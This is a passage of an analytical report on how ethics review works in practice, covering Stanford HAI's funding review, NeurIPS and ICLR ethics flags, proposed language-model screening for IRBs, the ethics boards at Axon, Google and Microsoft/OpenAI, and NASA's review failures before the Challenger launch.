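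The review's effect appeared more modest in the interviews, which covered 15 projects. Four researchers could name a specific change they had made to their project, and six others expected the review to shape work that had barely started. One researcher could not act on the panel's comments because the team had already collected the data in question, so even a review before funding can come too late.

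In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, described how the review changed her team's project. The team was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are doing and adapt to them. The panel asked whether employers could use the sensors to monitor staff, which the team had not thoroughly considered. The researchers began looking at new ways to anonymize the data and expanded the project to study how people do and do not want others to use their data.

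These findings don't show how much harm the review prevented. The evaluation had no comparison group of projects that skipped the review, so some teams might have made the same changes anyway. Researchers judged the review's influence on their own work afterwards, and nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the ethics review and were probably more receptive than most. The organisers were also evaluating their own programme, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. Most respondents (73%) thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but a project that avoids criticism can still do harm.

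The first year also did not show how firm the panel would be. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects, but all of them went ahead. No survey respondent disagreed moderately or strongly with letting the panel reject proposals. In interviews, however, some engineers feared that a veto based on speculative harms would keep researchers away from the questions that most need study. A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority unless it also took the blame when an approved project went wrong.

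### The review since then

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, that by November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Bias had come up as a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Because these risks are so common, identifying one does little to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so the panel's value depends on how well it judges how severe each risk is.

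In one of the organisers' examples of a severe risk, a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the statement template, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then began developing a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

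The organisers wrote that when a team cannot reduce the risks enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. They did not report how often this had happened or whether HAI had ever refused a grant as a result.

The requirement was still in force in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and required a one-page ESR statement from every applicant. It listed the panel's recommendation last among seven selection criteria. Grant holders must submit a final report on their findings, impact and future plans, but the call does not require them to show that they kept their ethical commitments. In 2021 the organisers had planned to use annual grant reports to check this.

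The panel can require a review only from researchers who want HAI funding. Bernstein and colleagues responded to concerns about academic freedom by noting that researchers could seek funding elsewhere, but this also means that a team with a dangerous idea can avoid the review if it has another sponsor. The Stanford Daily reported that some researchers had asked the panel to look at projects outside the grant process, and that the panel had begun expanding into other areas of engineering and technology.

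### From impact statements to ethics reviewers at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. Those with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, thought the rule could get researchers into the habit of anticipating harm, but warned that people without training might write shallow statements that falsely reassured readers. They cited an earlier experiment in which a British funder asked applicants for nanoscience funding to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society.

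Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. In 2020 NeurIPS sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. The conference had 9,467 submissions that year, so the advisers saw about one in 730.

The following year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and introduced ethics guidelines. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) report in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that the conference accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds.

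The number of flagged papers then grew. NeurIPS (2023) reported 474 in 2022 (4.4% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.8%). In the datasets and benchmarks track, the rate fell from 25% to 11%. The ethics review chairs saw the falling rates as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the rates would also fall if reviewers became less watchful. The chairs did not report how many flagged papers the conference rejected.

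Flags for discrimination, bias and fairness in the main track rose from 47 to 122. Part of the increase probably comes from a change to the form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and they did so for 80 papers. In 2023 they had to choose at least one area of concern.

Under the rules NeurIPS (2026) published in May, only the programme committee, which runs the main review, decides whether to accept a paper. Ethics reviewers usually see only flagged papers. They comment on the risks and recommend changes. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but such rejections are rare, and in past cases the organisers have invited authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics review. This protects researchers from unfair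 suspicion, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the reviewers found or whether the authors acted on it.

### How far reviewers agree

In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers to find out how much its decisions depended on who was reviewing. One committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). There were only 3 papers that both committees flagged.

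These figures suggest that the first committee caught roughly 14% of the papers that deserved a flag, since it flagged 3 of the 22 that the second committee flagged. This estimate assumes that every flag was justified and that the committees worked independently. If some flags were mistaken, the detection rate could have been higher. But for each committee to have caught half of the papers that deserved a flag, only about 6 of its 22 or 23 flags could have been right. So either the committees missed most of the risky papers or most of their flags were false alarms.

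The estimate is based on only three shared papers and treats risk as yes-or-no, although many papers are borderline. The organisers attributed the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. NeurIPS adopted its code of ethics only in 2023, and the clearer categories since then may have improved agreement.

### Review after the work is finished

By the time a conference receives a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments, so any harm to the people involved has already happened. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, debated a study of internet censorship that had already used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the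 ethical controversy.

Late review could still influence what researchers do next. To test this, Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Reviewers flagged 2,498 papers between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of those 1,857 papers, read each possible match, and confirmed 446 matches. They then compared the earlier and later versions of the research that had caused the concern.

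The authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 cases and had mainly changed how they discussed the issue in another 153. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as a safety evaluation, participants' consent, the removal of identifying details or tighter limits on access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new panel at the next conference might not raise it. Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One regarded peer review as "really about an editorial process" and not as a reason to change the research.

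The 17% figure could understate the influence of flags, because the sample excludes authors who abandoned a project after a flag and those who made changes and had their paper accepted at the first attempt. It could also overstate that influence, since some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The team did not assess whether each flag was justified. If ICLR's reviewers are as inconsistent as the NeurIPS committees were in 2021, ignoring some of the flags may have been reasonable.

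Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without passing the earlier review to the new panel. This would make it harder for authors to escape a valid criticism by changing conferences, and the fresh assessment would give them some protection against a mistaken one. They also suggest that authors make a short ethics submission before the main research begins, as a condition for submitting the full paper later. This would bring conferences closer to Stanford's model, but they would have to review plans for many papers that nobody finishes.

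The advantage of late review is that reviewers can examine the actual data, methods and results. The Stanford panel sees only a plan, which may change later, as the plan for the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment apparently did. A funder can delay the start of a project, while a conference can deny researchers a prestigious publication. ICLR keeps even rejected papers online, so rejecting a paper that describes a dangerous method does not keep that method from anyone.

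| Question | Stanford | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Projects that HAI wants to fund. | Mainly papers that the programme committee has flagged. |
| Information | A plan and the researchers' own statement of risks. | The finished paper. |
| Judgement | Panelists found new risks in 26 of 35 seed proposals. | Two committees mostly flagged different papers in 2021. |
| Escalation | Unresolved cases go to HAI's leadership. | Ethics reviewers advise the programme committee. |
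| Authority | The panel can delay a grant, but HAI decides. | The committee can reject a paper but cannot stop the research. |
| Independence | Professors judge colleagues at their own university. | Volunteers judge papers by others in their field. |

### Reviewers' time and screening by language models

The Stanford panel had about 15 members in its first year. Two of them read each proposal, so each member read five or six. Bernstein and colleagues expected that 100 or 400 proposals would overwhelm the professors. They suggested that staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students could do a first sort and clear about half of the proposals. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes a similar arrangement, on a larger scale, in the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and staff at the European Research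 Council checked whether proposals that raised no immediate issues needed a full screening. At least two outside experts did that screening, and the most serious or complex cases went to a deeper assessment.

At NeurIPS the shortage is probably at an earlier stage, when someone has to notice a problem and flag the paper. That task falls mainly to ordinary reviewers, who are also checking the technical work. In 2023 the conference had 396 ethics reviewers for 502 flagged papers, and in 2026 it asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main programme in 2025. At the 2023 flagging rate for the main track, about 690 of those would go to ethics review, which a pool the size of the 2023 one could handle.

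A language model could read every submission. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, propose this for IRBs, which also suffer from delays and inconsistent decisions. They would train a model on the ethics literature and on a board's past decisions, and let it look up current rules and local policies. The model would check whether an application was complete, point out contradictions and likely ethical issues, and compare it with similar cases. Board members would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision.

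The evidence for this is thin so far. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early test in which four general-purpose models each read seven case studies. Every model identified several ethical issues in each case, but there were important omissions. The researchers who ran the test concluded that boards should use models only alongside human review. Newer models may well miss less.

The main objection is that board members would stop looking for problems themselves. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that members may engage less deeply if they believe a model has already done most of the work, and that their ethical skills could decline over time. This could get worse as the models improve, because people have little reason to check a screener that is nearly always right. If the board used the model to decide which applications receive a full review, members might never see the applications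 the model had wrongly cleared.

Critics also doubt that a model can weigh competing values or understand what a particular community would find acceptable. Training it on a board's records may help with local context, but the model would also learn that board's habits, including any tendency to correct consent forms while neglecting larger risks. A model given only the application is as easy to mislead as a human reader. An applicant could falsely state in the form that participants had consented, as the Zurich team did in its instructions to a model.

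Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. A useful one would give the same applications, some with known flaws and some without, to boards that use a model and boards that do not. Researchers could then count the sound projects each group flagged and the flaws it missed, including flaws that the model had overlooked and board members had to find on their own.

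## Company boards that were overruled or bypassed: Axon, Google and Microsoft

A company that sets up an ethics board usually chooses the members, controls most of what they see, and can close the board at any time. Axon, Google and Microsoft have each had a review board fail publicly. Axon's board left by far the most complete record, because its members published reports while they served and most of them wrote another after resigning.

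Axon Enterprise makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon that 94% of American police agencies use, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. In April 2018 Axon announced an AI ethics board of eight experts, including academics, technologists, a police chief and a sheriff. The board's mandate was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

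At their first meeting the members set out operating principles, worded as promises by Axon. The company would let the board discuss any new AI product with substantial ethical risks while Axon was still considering it, and would consult the board again before launching it. Employees worried about a product could go to an ombudsperson on the board instead of their own managers. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, was a board member.

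The members signed non-disclosure agreements that let them speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but required them to keep quiet about any product Axon dropped. Axon could therefore show them its plans early, but outsiders may never hear of the board's clearest successes, the products that Axon abandoned on its advice.

On the day Axon's board launched, a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to it that it would have no legitimacy unless people from the most heavily policed communities were at the centre of its work. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements.

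### The advice Axon followed

The first major subject Axon's ethics board examined was face recognition on body cameras. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify its use ethically, and that it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. Manufacturers' claims of 99% accuracy were little guide to how it would perform on a moving camera in poor light. The board preferred to assess false matches and missed matches separately, because their consequences depend on how the technology is used. A false match may be tolerable in a search for a missing person, but in a search for wanted criminals it could lead an officer to approach an innocent person expecting a confrontation.

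The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised serious ethical concerns and said the company would not sell it on body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The promise probably required little change at Axon in the short run, because the company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, although they were following the research.

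Members later listed other results in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation on licence plate readers, and formed a group of community leaders to comment on its products. The withdrawal is the best evidence of the board's influence, since Axon had already spent money on the tool. The members were judging their own achievements, but they had reason to criticise the company when they wrote the statement.

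The board's influence on Axon's licence plate readers is less clear. The board made 15 recommendations on them, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. One was that police agencies should own the data and that nobody should sell it for commercial purposes. Axon said it would comply, but also that it had handled digital evidence this way for years, so it would probably have done the same without a board. Its press release mentioned the board repeatedly and described the product as the industry's first such system built with an "ethical design".

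The pledge on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). About 50 officers wore the cameras. According to Police1, one watch list held 6,341 people and another held 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant. The software did not alert officers to matches, and staff checked its accuracy later at the station, so a false match should not have led to an arrest on the street.

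Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and denied that it was a product launch. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Axon could argue that it had kept its word, since Smith had only promised not to sell the technology for the time being. Face recognition may also have improved a good deal since 2019. The original board, which no longer existed, had expected to reconsider the question as the technology improved.

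### A year of work on a Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. An ordinary Taser works at up to 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person from further away may use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone could prevent some of those shootings.

According to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), board members reviewing the proposal ruled out uses such as controlling crowds at protests. They chose the most persuasive use, situations in which approaching someone would endanger an officer, and designed the safest trial they could. A legislature would have to authorise the trial. An officer would have to be at the scene, and the Taser could not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that firing it would follow the rules. Axon could disable the device if a police agency misused it.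 The board settled these conditions before asking whether the trial should go ahead.

Some members wanted to know whether Tasers reduce violence, and Axon paid a social scientist to review the research. Only three studies provided any evidence about cause and effect, and their findings conflicted. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and their use of guns did not fall. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not randomly assigned who carried them. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was a training exercise in which nobody was in danger.

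In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The majority also took seriously the possibility that the drones would save lives, but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. The board had designed them for an ideal police agency, but the United States has some 18,000 agencies, which vary greatly in quality. Many do not enforce their own rules, and officers who abuse a weapon rarely pay damages themselves. A study in Florida found that in an average year just under 1,100 officers working in the state had previously been fired by another agency there. A successful trial could lead to sales to less careful agencies, or encourage competitors to sell armed drones without safeguards.

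Much of this reasoning concerned what other people might do with the product years later, which an IRB would have had to leave aside.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The drones might sit behind covers in school ceilings until a remote operator activated one and steered it using the school's cameras.

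The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated this use. For years it had also warned Axon against constant surveillance. Axon told the members about the announcement shortly beforehand, and they urged the company to hold back. They doubted the idea would work, because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser. They also objected that a drone could not get through a closed door, and Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

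Members had always known that Axon could reject their advice, and it had done so before. This time they objected that the company had promised to consult them and had instead given them a few days' notice at most. They had not yet explained the reasons for their vote, and Axon had announced a much more ambitious version of the product than the one they had just advised against. Axon could point out that the operating principles promised consultation before a launch and that it was announcing a development project, but the principles also covered products it was still considering.

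Smith defended the announcement as the start of a public debate. He had written, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality", as quoted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022). In an interview reported in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman pointed out that even on its own best timeline, Axon would not have a product for a couple of years. The company therefore had time for a few more weeks of discussion with its board, though there is some merit in showing the public an idea before building it.

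Nine of the twelve members announced their resignation on 6 June, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the project. Smith said it was unfortunate that they had left before the company had a chance to address their technical questions. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and 7 in Britain. The council comments on a limited number of products, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). The old board could in theory comment on every AI product, and it also offered advice Axon had not asked for.

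### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Eight outside members were to advise the company on difficult questions raised by its AI principles, including face recognition. They planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions.

Google employees organised a petition against a council member, Kay Coles James. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, and the petitioners objected to her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to another member, who headed a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced his resignation from the council on Twitter in protest at how Google had set it up. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

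Google's council never met, so nobody can judge its advice. Google had a reason to want some disagreement on the council, since its products reach people of every political view. But it announced the members before finding out whether its staff would accept them or whether they would accept each other. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise make the first appointments.

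### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Its job was closer to an IRB's than to that of Axon's board, because it examined a particular model at a fixed point before release.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* on a possible breach of this procedure, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

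Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. But Kokotajlo's account of how the board found out and failed to act remains an allegation.

Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors first heard about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. If that is right, the people with the most authority over OpenAI learned only by chance that Microsoft had skipped a safety review.

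### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper to help AI companies design a board that reduces risk. They divide the design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

A board may advise the company's directors, oversee releases or hear from whistleblowers. Axon's board advised on products and listened to employees, while Google's council would have discussed broader questions. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene, and the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work at that point. Such a board also needs a definition of "release" that covers small tests on real users. Otherwise a product team can expose the public to a model before anyone has reviewed it.

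A board's legal structure largely determines whether its decisions can bind the company. If the board is a separate legal entity, the company can sign a contract with it that makes its decisions binding, though the company can still ignore a decision and pay damages. None of the three boards had this kind of contractual independence. An internal board can get information more easily, but management can disband it, and its members may suffer for speaking out. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation.

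Membership affects how well a board understands a risk and whether others will trust it. Axon chose the first members, but the board suggested and approved later ones. That did not satisfy the civil rights groups, but the eight-to-four vote suggests that Axon had not filled the board with people who would agree with it.

A board's decision rules cover how members vote, when they can meet and whether the company must obey them. Axon's board had two full meetings a year, with other contact in between. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that cannot meet at short notice cannot handle emergencies. In June 2022, though, the members objected before the announcement and Axon ignored them. Requiring Axon to wait for the board's written reasons before announcing anything might have helped more than extra meetings, and a company could accept that rule more easily than a veto.

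Schuett and colleagues worry that a company could use its funding to influence a board. Axon paid board members $15,000 a year if they attended both meetings, but eight members still voted against the company's plan. Lack of information was a greater weakness. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused a request for information, but members could not ask about plans they didn't know existed.

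The table puts the report's six questions to the three boards.

| Question | Axon | Google | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI products with substantial ethical risks, under a promise by Axon. | General questions about AI. | New models before public release. |
| Information | Detailed briefings on the first drone plan, but little notice of the school version. | The council closed before its first meeting. | The board did not review the test in India beforehand. |
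| Judgement | Members studied the drone for a year and explained both sides of a split vote. | Untested. | Little is public about its reviews. |
| Escalation | Members objected to management, then resigned in public. | Employees petitioned the company. | OpenAI's directors reportedly heard of the test by chance. |
| Authority | Advice only. | Advice only. | It was meant to review releases, but Microsoft ran the test without it. |
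| Independence | Outsiders whom Axon paid. | Outsiders whom Google chose. | A joint body of the two companies it was checking. |

### Did the boards serve only reputation?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for principles and boards that a company maintains mainly to look responsible. Some of Axon's conduct fits that description. The company advertised the board's involvement when the advice suited a product, ruled out a face recognition product it was not building, and bypassed the board when it saw an opportunity after the Uvalde school shooting.

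The rest of the record is hard to explain as publicity alone. Axon withdrew the social media tool and paid for research that might have weakened the case for its main product. It also showed the board a controversial weapon more than a year before announcing it, and agreed that the board could publish a full report on its decision. The board seems to have had real influence when following its advice required small or moderate sacrifices, but much less when Smith was personally committed to a project and wanted to move quickly.

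A company's concern for its reputation can also make an advisory board more effective, because the board's main means of pressure is the company's fear of public criticism. If Axon had not cared how the board made it look, the resignations would have put no pressure on it. Google's council gave no advice that could test whether concern for reputation has this effect. The Deployment Safety Board worked mostly out of public view, so publicity was probably not its main purpose, yet Microsoft still ran a test without its review.

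### Resignation as a way to escalate

Schuett and colleagues list resignation, or the threat of it, among the ways a board without legal power can pressure a company. At Axon, Smith had the authority to act, and he already knew the members' objections. By resigning, the members appealed to customers, journalists and the public, who had no formal authority over the project but could make it harder for Smith to continue.

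Axon paused the project within days, and Friedman and colleagues wrote that it did so in light of the resignations. But the plan had also provoked a public backlash. EFF (2022), a digital rights group with a staff member who had served on the board, thanked both the members who resigned and the people who had protested on social media. The resignations and the backlash came at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say whether either alone would have led Axon to pause the project.

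The pause also left Axon free to return to the idea. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to try to make armed drones more acceptable. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon bought a maker of military drones later that year. Neither fact shows that Axon has put Tasers on drones in schools, but the resignations did not end its interest in drones.

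Resigning has serious drawbacks for board members. They can do it only once, and they then lose access to the company's plans while their non-disclosure agreements still cover its unannounced products. The company can then choose a new board with narrower duties. Threatening to resign would let members keep their seats if the company gave way, but the threat has to be credible, and Axon's members had only a few days to agree on one. Some might reasonably have stayed to try to influence the next product.

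For employees on an internal safety board, resigning also means giving up a salary and perhaps a career at the company. Kokotajlo was not on the Deployment Safety Board, but he made his allegations public only after leaving OpenAI, well over a year after the test in India. His account led Microsoft to correct the record.

Resigning from Axon's ethics board was most effective for raising alarm about one announcement, but it could not replace regular access to the company. When Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman was no longer on the board, where he could have questioned its engineers or asked for test results, and he took his objections to the press.

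## The Challenger launches and how a known fault came to be accepted

Axon and Microsoft bypassed their review boards, but the US space agency NASA followed its review procedure before launching the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A fault that NASA's engineers had known about for years destroyed the shuttle 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she came to explain the accident after years of work on NASA's records. She called the process the normalization of deviance: an organisation comes to accept, step by step, a departure from its own standard. Her 1996 book made the term widely known, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She found that NASA had gone through the same five steps launch after launch:

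1. Inspectors find a signal of danger on a shuttle that has returned.
2. Managers officially acknowledge it.
3. Engineers analyse the evidence.
4. Managers and engineers officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

If the shuttle comes back safely, NASA judges the next warning sign against the damage it has already accepted. Each decision changes the standard only slightly, but together the changes can move it far from the original.

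### From no damage to acceptable damage

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them in sections for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by the former attorney general William Rogers, found that under the original standard, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

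Doubts about the design arose before the first flight. In a 1977 test, pressure pulled the joint open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, so a leak past the first ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement about a week before the next launch.

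By then hot gas had damaged the rings in flight. In November 1981 it eroded one of them to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm). Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next launch. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by 90 thousandths of an inch at most. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths missing still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that basis, with a margin of about 5%.

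NASA's leak test was adding to the damage. Technicians pumped air into the joints to check the rings, and the air blew holes in the putty that later let through jets of hot gas. NASA raised the test pressure anyway, because at low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring. In the boosters' nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% to 56% after one increase and to 88% after another.

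In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints between sections. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that it could happen again. It still concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

Damage from a flight that April exceeded even the new standard. The first ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring had eroded too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to hold up a launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He blamed the damage on a leak test done at too low a pressure and expected the higher-pressure test to prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut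 on the Commission, later suggested to him that if the analysis was so wrong about the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the other joints.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that July that a failure could mean "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained of obstruction. A Thiokol manager began a report on the task force's work with the word "HELP!" In December the company asked NASA to close its formal record of the problem, which nobody had fixed. A Thiokol engineer told the Commission he had recommended this "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the record closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

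### The evening before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. In a teleconference with NASA managers on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching. Boisjoly feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F.

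George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, a senior executive asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund then changed his recommendation and supported the launch.

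Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that a flight was safe. This reversal left the engineers with almost no chance of winning the argument, because nobody could prove that the rings would fail when earlier flights with damaged rings had all come back. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass the dispute to the next level, so the officials with final authority over the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected.

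### Adding the undamaged flights

During the teleconference someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that temperature did not matter. The Commission found that the managers had compared only flights with damage. Seven flights had come back with damage in the joints between sections, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those temperatures show little pattern. The other 17 flights all took place at 66°F or above. When all 24 flights are compared, damage occurred on all four flights below 66°F and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

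| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage between sections |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 66 to 81°F | 20 | 3 (15%) |

The boosters from one of the warmer flights sank, which leaves 23 flights with known results. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged flights would be:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 1 in 250

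This somewhat overstates the case, because the line between cold and warm comes from the same data. The stronger leak test might also explain part of the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for these joints. But among the 15 flights since that change, damage appeared on all 4 cold flights and on only 2 of the 11 warmer ones. Including the nozzle joints weakens the contrast, because it raises the number of warmer flights with some heat damage to 10 out of 20.

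None of this showed what would happen at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F. Thiokol had fired boosters on the ground at 40 to 49°F without damaging the rings, although workers had smoothed the putty before those tests. When NASA asked Boisjoly for numbers that evening, he said he could not quantify his concern. He could still have given a much better answer with the full flight record, which NASA and Thiokol already had.

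### Why the reviews did not help

Before each flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review in stages. Thiokol certified its boosters in writing, Marshall reviewed them, and the review then moved through the Johnson Space Center to headquarters. All these reviews took place, but the level below had already classified the problem as acceptable each time it was passed up.

In February 1985 Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis that highlighted low temperature. Headquarters got a single page, which called the risk acceptable and left out temperature. Marshall no longer considered erosion an anomaly, so it left erosion out of the anomaly reports it sent to higher levels. Officials at headquarters did receive a detailed briefing that August, but the briefers advised that it was safe to continue flying. The Commission thought the briefing should have led NASA to correct the fault before flying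 again. The review papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Doubts disappear as people condense technical evidence for their superiors, without anyone having to hide them. NASA's safety staff might have offered another route for those doubts, but the Commission noted that nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference.

| Question | NASA before the Challenger accident |
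|---|---|
| Scope | Every flight had to pass the review. |
| Information | Senior officials relied on summaries from the managers whose work they were reviewing. |
| Judgement | Engineers recognised the danger of cold, but managers compared only damaged flights. |
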